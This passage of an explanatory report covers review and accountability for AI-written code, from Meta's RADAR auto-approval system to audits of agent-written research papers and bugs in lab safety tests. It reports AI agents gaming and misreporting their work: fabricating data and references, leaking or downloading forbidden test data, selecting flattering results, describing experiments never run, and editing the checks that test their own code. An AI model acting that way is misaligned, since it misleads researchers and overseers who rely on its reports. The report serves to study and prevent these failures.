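Codex benefited mostly from having any second review. For Claude, only the different reviewer did harm. The formula helps explain why independence isn't enough, since a reviewer's own miss rate also matters. Suppose the first check misses 30% of defects. Adding an independent reviewer that misses 60% leaves 18% of defects uncaught, which is barely better than the 19.5% left by a second reviewer that misses 30% with *r* at 0.5. A team can find out which pairing suits its code by testing several on its past defects.

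Few open-source projects seem to have tried having one agent review a different agent's code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the author and the reviewer were the same agent.

Automated tests can lose their independence too. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) points out that if an agent changes the testing pipeline in the same pull request as the code, and nobody reviews the change, a passing check gives no independent assurance. This is true even if the agent had a good reason for the edit, because it changed the check used to test its own work.

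### When an automated reviewer may approve alone

Merges without any human decision are still rare in open-source projects. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found only 54 that automation had authorised, or 0.07%. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone much further with a system called RADAR, described by Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. A change written by one of Meta's coding agents has to pass these steps:

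1. The agent works from a runbook, a fixed set of instructions for one type of task. Over the previous 60 days, changes from that runbook must have caused no production incidents and few reverts, and people must have rejected few of them.
2. RADAR excludes sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial-reporting rules. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that an agent can't alter the tests without human oversight.
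3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Runbooks with a strong record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, and other AI sources only if it is among the safest 20%.
4. An automated reviewer reads the code and sorts each part into safe categories, such as removing unused code, or risky ones, such as a logic error. It approves only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least eight out of ten.
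5. The change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

Changes written by people go through a similar process, but by default only the safest 5% qualify. A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures show that RADAR is good at selecting safe changes, but they don't show whether human review would have added anything. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the 10% of changes that the scoring model ranks as riskiest include 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would then cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged group, whoever reviewed them. To measure what human review adds,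 Meta would have to send a random share of the eligible changes to people and compare the results.

### Rules for spending human attention

Teams that still want people to read some of the code have to decide which parts. Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies they had used or seen used, and which two had helped most:

| Strategy | Used or seen used | Among the two most helpful |
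|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and decisions behind the change | 36% | 26% |
| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Authors explain how they made the change, including any use of AI | 18% | 10% |

Size limits may score low mainly because few developers had seen them. The survey collected opinions about what helped and didn't measure whether any strategy reduced the number of defects.

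**Tiers by risk.** A good risk score helps reviewers with limited time read more of the changes that would cause incidents. Suppose 20 of a team's 1,000 changes would cause an incident and its reviewers have time to read 100. They will read about two of the 20 if they choose at random, and 12 if they use a score as good as the one in Meta's example. Even with the score, nobody will read the other eight, and a model trained on past incidents may underrate a new kind of mistake. Reviewers used to judge risk partly by the author's record. One developer told Newman and colleagues that this no longer works because nobody knows how closely the author has looked at the code, so every pull request now needs the scrutiny once given to an intern's.

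Automated reviewers do worse on large changes. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a change's size cut the odds of catching the bug by about 41%, which would lower a 70% chance to about 58%. Bugs were also harder to catch in changes that mixed several kinds of files. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that human reviewers make a smaller proportion of useful comments on larger changes. This doesn't prove that splitting a given change would help. A fault in how two parts work together may become harder to see when the parts arrive in separate pull requests that each look correct.

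A human author who reads the agent's code before submitting it can remove obvious problems and will be better able to answer questions about it. An agent's review of its own work is not very independent. In Song's experiment, a review in the original conversation scored 27.1% on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms. A fresh session that saw only the finished work scored 28.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Self-review by the agent can still be worth running, since Codex fixed 21 failures in its own programs, but it works better as preparation for an independent review than as a replacement.

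**Reviewer rotation.** Regularly changing who reviews an agent's work might limit habituation and would spread knowledge of the code. Evidence for rotation is missing, and it wasn't among the strategies in the survey. Instead, 30% of reviewers had narrowed the part of the code base they cover, and they rated this among the more helpful ways to manage their attention. A newcomer may question an assumption that the regular reviewer no longer notices, but may also lack context, such as the fact that the shop sells abroad. A team could test rotation by planting known faults and comparing how many the regular and rotating reviewers catch.

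**Reading specifications and tests instead of code.** A specification is usually much shorter than the code, and a reviewer can see that a list of test cases has none for a customer in Lisbon without following the date calculations. But tests leave things out. Shen and colleagues examined 14,446 agent-written patches that had passed tests that people had screened for fairness, and 18.6% failed a stronger set. Some of the stronger tests demand too much, so the true share of faulty patches is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be negligible. Reading specifications and tests is therefore a good use of limited time only if a person has decided what the tests should cover and reads any change to them.

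### Merging without a human reader

Organisations disagree about whether a person must read every change. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the open-source project Debian require human review of every pull request.

The best argument for merging without a human reader is that some human reviews achieve little. A tired reviewer who approves a routine change in ten seconds delays it, adds very little protection, and has less time for the changes that matter. Claude Opus 5 caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that had escaped the original human review, and people were worse than models at catching severe bugs in the benchmark. Experts at Meta examined the incidents caused by changes RADAR had reviewed and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer",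 which seems to mean human review wouldn't have prevented them. For a small change that the team can undo within minutes, a faster merge may well be worth a slightly higher risk.

The best argument against removing human reviewers is that they can improve the result even if the model is the better reviewer. In the benchmark, Opus 5 missed 28.1% of the bugs alone and 17.9% together with the human reviewers, so removing the people would let about 57% more of these bugs through. People were also better at catching maintainability problems. And when one model writes and reviews thousands of changes, a single blind spot can put the same fault into many parts of a system.

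The figure for people and Opus 5 combines reviews they did separately. The controlled experiment suggests that a person who reads the AI's comments first may add less, because the comments redirect their attention. A team that keeps human reviewers for important changes could therefore ask them to write down their own findings before they read the AI's comments.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports lights-off operation only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and that a person should keep the final decision on the rest. RADAR largely follows this boundary, which is reasonable for now given the results of both studies. The rapid improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is a reason to review the boundary often.

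A team can estimate how often automatically merged changes contain serious faults by having people carefully read a random sample of them. If they read 300 and find no serious fault, the true rate is probably below 1%. A company that merges 10,000 changes a day this way would need a much larger sample, because a rate just under 1% could still let through nearly 100 serious faults a day.

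## Research code written by AI agents

Merging code that no human has read is safest when a bad change fails visibly and the team can undo it within minutes. Research code often meets neither condition. A faulty program can run to the end and print a wrong number, leading to a false conclusion that other people may build on for months. Tests help less than usual because they compare a result with an expected one, and researchers run experiments when they don't know what result to expect. The Lean proof library is an exception because Lean rejects invalid proofs regardless of who wrote them.

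### How a study can run and still be wrong

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to find out whether a model can predict which orders customers will return. The agent divides past orders into three sets. It trains several models on the training set, uses the validation set to choose one, and evaluates it on the test set, which stands in for future orders.

If test orders leak into the training set, the model can memorise them and might then score 95% on the test but only 70% on new orders. An agent with internet access can also find the answers online. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) left the research system Kosmos out of one comparison in *DiscoveryAgent* because Kosmos had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet.

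Choosing the metric after seeing the results is harder to spot, because every number in the report can be correct. If customers return 10% of orders, a model that always predicts "no return" is 90% accurate but useless, because it finds none of the returns. An agent that calculates both the accuracy and the share of returns found, but reports only the accuracy, hides that failure.

The report may also describe components that the code lacks. The shop's agent could credit its success to weather data that the program never loads. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent wrote in its report that one statistical technique had reduced error from 0.183 to 0.154, but the code used a different technique.

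An agent can introduce synthetic data into a study just to get a program to run. For example, if it can't connect to a database of orders, it may invent 10,000 orders, which may then appear in the report as real. An agent at Idaho National Laboratory did something similar when it made up data points from a graph.

Finally, an agent may never run an experiment it planned. The shop's plan might include a separate test on Christmas orders, which the agent drops when time runs short but still discusses in the report. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* documents four attempts to take an idea to a published paper with as little human help as possible. Three failed, and recurring problems included drifting from the planned method under pressure and declaring success despite obvious failures.

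### How often agents misreport their experiments

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how common some of these failures are. The researchers gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics, with three attempts at each, so each agent produced 39 papers. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers with little guidance. Two of the researchers then compared each paper with its code, logs and results files.

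| Share of papers with the problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results or methods don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Planned experiments or components missing | 20.5% | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Experiments too limited | 41.0% | 25.6% | 82.1% |

The first row represents two papers for Codex, 12 for Claude Code and 30 for Kimi Code, a difference too large to be explained by chance. In the third row, Codex and Claude Code differ by only one paper. Codex reported its work most reliably partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 11 for Claude Code and 13 for Kimi Code, and it often presented its work as a pilot study. More computing power didn't help. When the researchers reran Codex on eight of the topics with much faster hardware,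 its average review score fell slightly.

Someone who read only the papers could easily have missed these problems. An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for human-written papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). Other AI reviewers, who could also inspect the code and logs, scored the same papers 0.85 points lower, though some of that drop may come from the change of reviewer rather than the extra evidence. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the rates may be out of date, but the contrast between reading a paper and inspecting its files doesn't depend on those rates.

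### What an auditor can see in the logs

An earlier study from Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon University, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), tested directly how much the extra files help. It examined two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems couldn't have met it in training. In one experiment they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers at random, so even a perfect solution should score only about 80% or 70% on the test.

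The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In those runs it had used only part of the dataset or made up new data, rather than training on the test data. Its papers sometimes didn't disclose that the data was partial or made up. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two runs. Luo and colleagues found no deliberate choice of flattering metrics by either system, although Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended on which one the instructions listed first.

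Both systems favoured results that looked good on the test set. The researchers took five versions of a project and swapped their test scores, so that the best version in training and validation had the worst test score and the weakest version had the best. The AI Scientist v2 picked the best version 82% of the time before the swap and 31.5% of the time afterwards. It never picked the weakest version before the swap, but did so 49% of the time afterwards.

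Selection of this kind inflates results even if nobody fabricates anything. Suppose an agent tests 20 models on the same 1,000 orders, each model is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The best score will be about 73% by luck alone. A reader who sees only that score can't tell that the agent tested 19 other models, but the logs would show them.

Luo and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to audit projects for four flaws: unsuitable benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selective reporting. For each flaw, they prepared 200 projects, half of which had it. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For leaked test data, its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%, although the researchers had planted those leaks by hand because they found none that occurred naturally.

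Even with all the available material, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given flaw, more than three quarters of the auditor's flags for it would be false alarms. The study makes a good case for its recommendation to require logs and code with AI-generated papers, but the false alarms make the case for letting such an auditor reject papers by itself weaker.

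### Checking a paper against its repository

ReAgent, the method that Shen, Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, checks only whether the code does what the report describes. It uses GPT-5.4 and works in four steps.

1. It extracts each claim from the report, with the method, data, settings and result that the claim involves.
2. It finds the corresponding code and compares the two without running anything.
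3. It runs the experiments in an isolated environment. It may fix small obstacles such as a wrong file path, but it may not change the method.
4. It labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced, and lists the evidence.

The "blocked" label keeps a claim from being mistaken for false when a file needed to check it is missing. In one project, a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page instead, so ReAgent could run only the last stage and got a lower score than reported. The lower score resulted from a broken download, so it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

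The researchers started with 188 projects from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published AI methods. They had to set aside 92, mostly because the data or trained models were no longer available. They checked the other 96 themselves and found at least one mismatch between report and code in 28 (29%). The most common mismatches were a method that differed substantially from its description (10 projects) and leaked test data or answers (7).

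Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but eight of those projects still didn't match their descriptions. A rerun shows only that the code produces the number, so someone also has to read the code to learn what the number measures.

Going by the published rates, ReAgent's reading of the code caught 23 of the 28 mismatched projects and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. Codex, using the same model and files but not the four steps, caught 19 and wrongly flagged 47. The steps helped most by preventing false alarms. All the projects came from one system, and the 92 that nobody could check may have been worse.

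### Errors that agree with each other

In November, Dong (2026) looked for the limits of such checks in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. The study began with 74 correct scientific programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, each with one sound report and one faulty report. In 49 of the faulty cases, the report, the results file and the log disagreed. In the other 25, the same false value appeared in all three, either 1,000 times too large or off by 5%.

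An automatic check that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 consistent errors. GPT-5.6 Terra, reading the same files four times, flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, though two of those flags were based on wrong calculations. Rerunning the programs missed only four faults, all in values close to zero. Rerunning works here because the programs were correct, whereas a faulty program would reproduce its mistake.

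The model was much less dependable at judging programs. After eight readings, it flagged 73% of the defective ones and 36% of those that passed their tests. An earlier wording of the task had produced 88% and 69%, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The model also missed all 20 data tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with shuffled target values. A short script can find duplicated rows, so a research team should use scripts as well as the model's review. Dong used small files and planted most of the faults, so an audit of a project that ran for weeks may go worse.

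In another November paper, Queen and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor helps people find errors. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into an AI-written paper. Four received the paper and the code. The other four also had the writing agent's complete research record and an audit agent that could answer questions about it. The second group found an average of 3.5 inserted errors, compared with 0.25 in the first.

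The four reviewers in the first group found only one inserted error between them, so that fourteenfold difference compares 14 errors with one. The reviewers who had the audit agent also had the records, so the trial can't show how much each one helped. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the records matter a great deal. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick out 25 falsified claims among 50, its F1 score was 0.97 with the system's records and 0.27 without them. It did less well with the records of two other systems, where the evidence was scattered across notebooks and logs.

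### Scientific software and the move to verification

Much research code is software that other scientists reuse, and its output can often be checked against the correct results of an older program. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026), a field report led by OpenAI, describes eight projects that used coding agents to work on such software, most of them in biology. In seven, people spent most of their effort on verification. They decided what counted as correct, built the checks and investigated discrepancies, while the agents wrote most of the code. The report also found that an agent's judgement that it had finished was not reliable.

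People can supervise an agent less when its output can be checked exactly, as the exception shows. In a project to speed up HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing, the new program had to produce the same output as the old one, byte for byte. The agent built its own checks, made the program 31% faster and needed almost no human help after the first prompt.

Few of the other projects had such a strict standard. The team that rewrote STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches RNA fragments to a genome, had to follow individual fragments through both versions to get beyond 90% agreement. Agreement eventually reached about 99.8% on a small yeast dataset. In another project, an agent added new methods to a rewrite of bayesm, a statistics package. The averages looked plausible, but further tests, including one on simulated data with known answers, showed that the methods were defective.

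Checks can also be wrong. HelixForge inserts known mutations into DNA data to test whether other programs find them. An early check reported an imbalance in its output that was caused by how the check sampled the data, and the agent responded by changing the working code. A reviewer who saw only the final, passing check would have had no reason to suspect that the early check was wrong or that the agent had changed the code because of it.

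The teams volunteered their projects after the fact and reported their own results, and OpenAI sells one of the leading coding agents, so the report can't show how often such projects succeed. But its claim that verification is the bottleneck is convincing, because it makes OpenAI's own product look less complete.

### Code review inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories use research code to train models, measure what they can do and test whether they are safe. Agents write much of it, including most of the code Anthropic uses to develop its future models, according to a TIME story cited in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

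Anthropic has disclosed some of its checks on this code. An automated reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws before code is merged, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). The company calls human review a growing bottleneck and estimates that automated review could have prevented about a third of the past bugs it analysed, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*. One Anthropic risk report also lists pull request monitoring and automatic monitoring of staff use of Claude Code among its safeguards.

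To judge whether the procedures described in these disclosures protect a safety test, an outsider would need to know who reads the test's code, whether the reviewer is independent of the model being tested, and how many planted faults the review catches. Independence matters because a model that writes, reviews and takes a test could repeat the same misunderstanding at each step.

Outside reviewers have seen somewhat more than the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automating AI research, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. METR saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's case relied heavily on evidence that the public can't inspect, including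 internal tests of research ability, so readers of the risk report can't find bugs in those tests.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an external review for the August report but hadn't. The report did contain a review by Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code. Such a review can cover far more code than a person could read, but it can't replace a reviewer from outside the company.

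### How a bug makes a model look safer or more able

A safety test usually consists of a set of tasks, a program that gives them to the model, and a grader that scores the replies. A fault in any of these changes the score even though the model stays the same.

| Fault in the test | Effect on the score | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| The program counts a crashed run as a refusal | Fewer harmful replies | Safer |
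| A hacking test lacks a tool the model needs | Fewer attacks succeed | Less able, and therefore safer |
| The test questions were in the training data | More correct answers | More able |
| The grader accepts any reply in the right format | More correct answers | More able |

The first fault is easy to quantify. If a model gives harmful replies to a share *h* of requests, and a share *b* of runs crash at random and count as refusals, then:

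**measured rate = *h* × (1 − *b*)**

If half the runs crash and are counted as harmless, a model that gives harmful replies 8% of the time will appear to do so 4% of the time. It would then pass a laboratory's release limit of 5%. Adding more runs would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure without correcting it.

Faults that produce welcome results probably survive longest, because a team has less reason to look for a bug in the test when the score is reassuring than when it is alarming. Laboratories can reduce this bias by including cases with known answers in every run. For example, if a dummy model that always complies passes the safety test, the test is broken.

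A silent fault can last for months. From May 2025 to April 2026, an Anthropic classifier that should have screened conversations for biological risks didn't run on a system that collected feedback from contractors. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the log entries that would have revealed the problem. The Next Web reported that the gap covered 133 million conversations. When Anthropic found it, the company retroactively raised its rating of one chemical and biological risk, though no higher than "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An engineer could have made this mistake as easily as an agent, and in either case, sending a dangerous test message through the system each week would have exposed it within days.

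A faulty test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Dong's study, which an AI agent designed, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly sound reports, an apparent false-alarm rate of 16%. But eight of those 12 reports contained defects that the study's construction had introduced, such as a wrong unit label. Without those eight, the rate is about 6%. Dong discovered the defects by reading every flag on a supposedly sound report, as the study plan required.

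### The postmortem of a wrong result

Unlike the outage that prompts an ordinary postmortem, a wrong result has no definite beginning or end. A revert corrects the code but leaves the false number in reports, slides and other people's decisions, so investigators also have to trace everything that depended on the result.

Suppose the shop discovers in June that its agent had let test orders into the training data. The postmortem might contain these entries:

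| Question | Entry for the study of returned orders |
|---|---|
| What was wrong, and since when? | Test orders in the training set since a commit on 3 March |
| Which claims depended on it? | The model's 95% accuracy, and its lead over the old method |
| Which claims didn't? | The overall return rate, which a separate program calculates |
| Who relied on the claims? | The warehouse manager, who cut staff for handling returns; an agent that used the report to plan a second study |
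| What must the team rerun? | The training, the comparison with the old method, and the second study |
| What data can it use? | Orders placed since March, because the agent has already seen the old test set |
| Whom will it tell? | Everyone who relied on the claims, with a correction at the top of the report |
| What will prevent a repeat? | An automatic check for orders that appear in two sets, and a test set that the agent can't open |

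To fill in the second row, the team needs a record of which version of the code and data produced each number. Without one, it has to treat every result since 3 March as suspect. It should also look at ideas that the agent abandoned, because a bug may have made a good method look bad. Nobody will have published anything about such a method, so the loss will go unnoticed unless someone reads the logs.

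The team should decide how to run the corrected analysis before it sees any new results. An agent told to "fix the study" could otherwise try several corrections and keep the one that comes closest to 95%, which would replace one error with selective reporting.

Queen and colleagues describe a real case that follows most of these steps. They had told their agent, which was building a model to predict the effects of mutations in proteins, not to download the test data. An audit agent later traced some stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the project to the end of round five, blocked the relevant web addresses, reran the work from round six and audited the later rounds for further access. They could keep the first five rounds only because the system had saved a complete copy of the project after each step.

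Anthropic couldn't rerun the conversations that its classifier had missed, but it had kept the logs, which it scanned with Claude Sonnet 5. Staff then read 62 conversations that were flagged as high-risk and didn't come from the company's own testers. They found none that had given an attacker usable help. The February risk rating had depended on the classifier, so the company had to correct the rating as well as the setting.

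When a team can't rerun everything, it should begin with the results behind decisions that are hard to reverse. The shop would start with the results behind its staffing decision, and an AI laboratory would start with the safety tests for models already in use, because a corrected score may show that a model should not have passed.

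## Who answers for code that a model wrote

After the shop discovers the leaked test orders, someone has to rerun the study, correct the report and warn the warehouse manager. An agent can do much of this work, but the shop can't hold it to a promise or discipline it for breaking one. Teams therefore make a person responsible for the work, usually whoever submitted the change.

### Accountability, blame, liability and authorship

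Accountability is the duty to explain a change, repair it and bear the consequences. It differs from blame, which is a judgement that someone acted wrongly. Legal liability, an obligation to pay compensation or a fine, usually falls on a company. Authorship refers only to who or what produced the code.

Different parties can be responsible for the same fault in different ways. Suppose a coding agent wrote a shop's discount check with the wrong time zone. The developer who submitted the code has to explain and repair it, even if they did nothing wrong. The manager who cancelled the trial release to meet a deadline may deserve most of the blame, and the shop may owe its customers refunds. "The model wrote it" can be true, but it doesn't settle who must fix the fault, who is to blame or who owes compensation.

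### What the submitter-answers rule assumes

The most common rule is that whoever submits a change answers for it as if they had typed every line. Many developers in the online discussions that Baltes and colleagues analysed endorsed the norm "It's not AI's code, it's my code". One organisation had written it into policy: "Ownership of a PR always rests with you." Bhave and colleagues' rules for nuclear-grade software treat the human developer as the fully accountable author. They also require an independent human reviewer, and an AI system can't fill that role. Some teams also hold whoever merges the change responsible.

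The rule is simple, and it gives submitters a reason to check the code before a colleague spends time on it. But it is fair only if the submitter could understand the change, had time to read it, was free to refuse it and can fix it later.

Submitters have the most control over whether they understand the code, since they can read it and ask questions. Reading it shows what it does, but often not why the model wrote it that way. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, 2026) points out that people accept AI-written changes without seeing the model's reasoning. A model's strengths and weaknesses are also uneven and harder to learn than a colleague's. Some submitters don't try to understand the code. One developer quoted by Baltes and colleagues asked a submitter whether they knew what their code did and withheld approval after learning that they didn't. Any team can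 ask the same question, preferably when the submitter can't consult the agent first.

Submitters have less control over how much time they have to read the code. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes and a manager expects 15 AI-written changes a day, reading alone takes five hours. A developer who also has to instruct the agent, run tests and attend meetings will skim some of the changes. The rule still makes the developer answer for those, even though the manager set the number of changes.

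Freedom to refuse can mean refusing to use the tool or refusing a particular change. In *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, Merz (2026) writes that at Meta, where Merz worked until a layoff in May, engineers had to generate at least 90% of their code with AI to get a decent performance rating. Merz's next employer expected 100%. This is one engineer's account, but it fits the usage target at Amazon and the output target at the company that He and colleagues studied. A developer with such a target can still reject a bad draft and ask the agent for another, but loses the option of writing a delicate part by hand. A tight deadline can make rejecting drafts difficult too.

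The duty to repair is hardest to enforce when the submitter leaves, because the team has to take over the repairs without the submitter's memory of what the change was for. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), research on popular GitHub projects found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors but supplied only 1.7% of commits. They were never likely to be available a year later, but an agent lets them submit far more code for the maintainers to inherit. In the companion paper on trust, Rahman and colleagues found that 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

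### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

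The rule that whoever submits code answers for it can easily produce the same result. A developer who approves 30 agent-written changes a day to meet a quota is formally able to reject each one but has little chance of spotting a subtle fault. After an outage, the company can point to the developer's approval and may never discuss the quota.

The comparison with flight 447 is weaker for ordinary code review, because the pilots had only minutes to work out what was happening, while a developer can usually leave a pull request open until the next day, run more tests or ask for a smaller change. The comparison fits much better when an agent acts directly on a live system, as at PocketOS, where the database and its backups were gone within nine seconds.

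Defenders of the rule reply that some named person must be able to explain and fix the code. An engineer dealing with a failing checkout page at night needs to know whom to call. The model's vendor knows nothing about the shop's customers, and if the whole department owns the code, each member may assume that someone else will fix it. Dorner and colleagues observe that tools can't bear responsibility, and that who has the authority to judge a change becomes less clear when AI writes the code, flags its defects and proposes the fixes. Some developers they surveyed expected human review to continue partly because of the risk of lawsuits.

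The objection and the reply are mostly about different parts of accountability. A named person does have to explain and repair a change, and the submitter is usually the best choice if the company allows enough time for the work. But penalties such as a lost bonus or dismissal should depend on what the person could control, so a manager who set an impossible quota should have to explain it in the same postmortem.

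### How peer review shares responsibility

Colleagues who review a change share responsibility for it. Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed 16 software engineers for *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), then ran four focus groups with five or six participants each. The interviewees felt accountable for the quality of their code for individual reasons: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their work and concern for their reputation.

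In the first hour of each focus group, participants reviewed code together, and the researchers saw responsibility for its quality shift from the individual to the group once colleagues had examined it. In the second hour, an AI model reviewed the code, and this shared responsibility broke down. The researchers argue that this happened because accountability between colleagues is mutual and "one cannot be accountable to an LLM". *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, 2025) describes the accountability that remained as private, with engineers answering to their own professional standards and no longer to their peers.

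Losing the social side of review could affect the quality of the code. Engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (Alami and Ernst, 2024) described review as a powerful check on their work, and one compared it to being judged.

The evidence comes from small groups, and every group worked with the AI reviewer second, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. The model also reviewed the code rather than writing it. Even so, the finding suggests that automated reviewers have a drawback that counts of caught defects don't measure. A submitter whose only reviewer is a model has nobody to share the responsibility with, which makes the crumple zone problem worse.

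### Who pays for the review

An agent can make a change much cheaper to write without making it any cheaper to check. Rahman and colleagues call the difference "reviewability debt". It is the work left to the reviewer when a pull request looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unclear. Their October 2026 paper asked the 239 practitioners who took part in the trust survey how they limit this cost. Most set conditions before they begin a detailed review:

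| Condition for reviewing an AI-written pull request | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It passes the automated tests | 66.5% |
| It has a clear description or purpose | 56.9% |
| There is evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| It includes an explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% |
| The same conditions as for any other pull request | 19.2% |

Respondents could choose several answers. A vague, generic description was the most common reason to postpone or skip a review, chosen by 64.9%.

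Passing tests was often not enough for approval. If a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, passed its tests, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept it from a human without asking for more explanation, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI. The gap was smaller for simple clean-up work, at 86.2% against 73.6%. As with the trust questions, question order probably exaggerated these differences. The AI question also referred specifically to explanation from a human.

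Some respondents saw the exchange as unfair. One described a change that saves its author ten minutes but takes an hour of the reviewer's time. Of the 128 people who gave usable written answers about effort, 57.0% said they put more effort into a review when the contributor had visibly put work into the change. When a change seemed to come straight from a prompt, 45.3% described switching to something like an audit, with less teaching and more attention to risk.

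Most reviewers would still give newcomers a chance. If they suspected that a stranger had submitted AI output and might disappear, 55.6% would first ask for a demonstration of understanding, and only 12.6% would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output. They judged newcomers mainly by behaviour during the review: 82.4% gave high weight to a professional response to feedback, while 23.4% gave high weight to an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues argue that responding well is hard without understanding the change. That may not remain true for long, since a contributor can paste the reviewer's comment into an agent and post its polite, competent reply, though understanding would be harder to fake in a short conversation.

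Any such condition moves work back to the submitter, which is reasonable when the submitter is the one saving time. Reviewers reported their own practices in the survey, mostly by choosing from lists of answers, so the survey can't show whether these conditions save time or prevent failures.

### Rules inside companies

A company can require a senior engineer to approve AI-written code, a rule that Amazon denies having introduced after its March outages. Senior engineers may know more about how parts of the system interact, but there are few of them. Suppose eight junior engineers each submit five AI-written changes a day and two senior engineers have to approve them all. Each senior engineer would have 20 changes to review, which would take nearly seven hours at 20 minutes each. They will soon approve some without reading them properly, and they will take the blame when those changes fail.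 Experienced engineers can also miss obvious mistakes. Merz describes one of the best programmers on the team at Meta trying to merge AI-written code with a glaring design mistake.

Naming an owner for each change, or for each part of the code, takes less work. Everyone knows whom to ask, and this remains true when an owner leaves if the company reassigns the code. The arrangement works badly if one person owns more code than they can know. A company could check for this by picking a file at random and asking its owner to explain it.

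Companies may also require submitters to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure helps investigators later, but it doesn't commit anyone to anything. Rahman and colleagues consider disclosure alone too weak and propose that each change also record what a person revised, which tests they ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. The nuclear software rules come close to this, and Bhave and colleagues would send back any contribution without the required records. There is a lack of evidence on whether these company rules reduce failures.

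### The Linux kernel drops its AI tag

Open-source projects publish their rules and argue about them in public. The Linux kernel project issued its AI policy with version 7.0 in April 2026. The policy was meant to keep a human accountable for every proposed change, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must report whatever it couldn't build or test, and it must never send anything itself.

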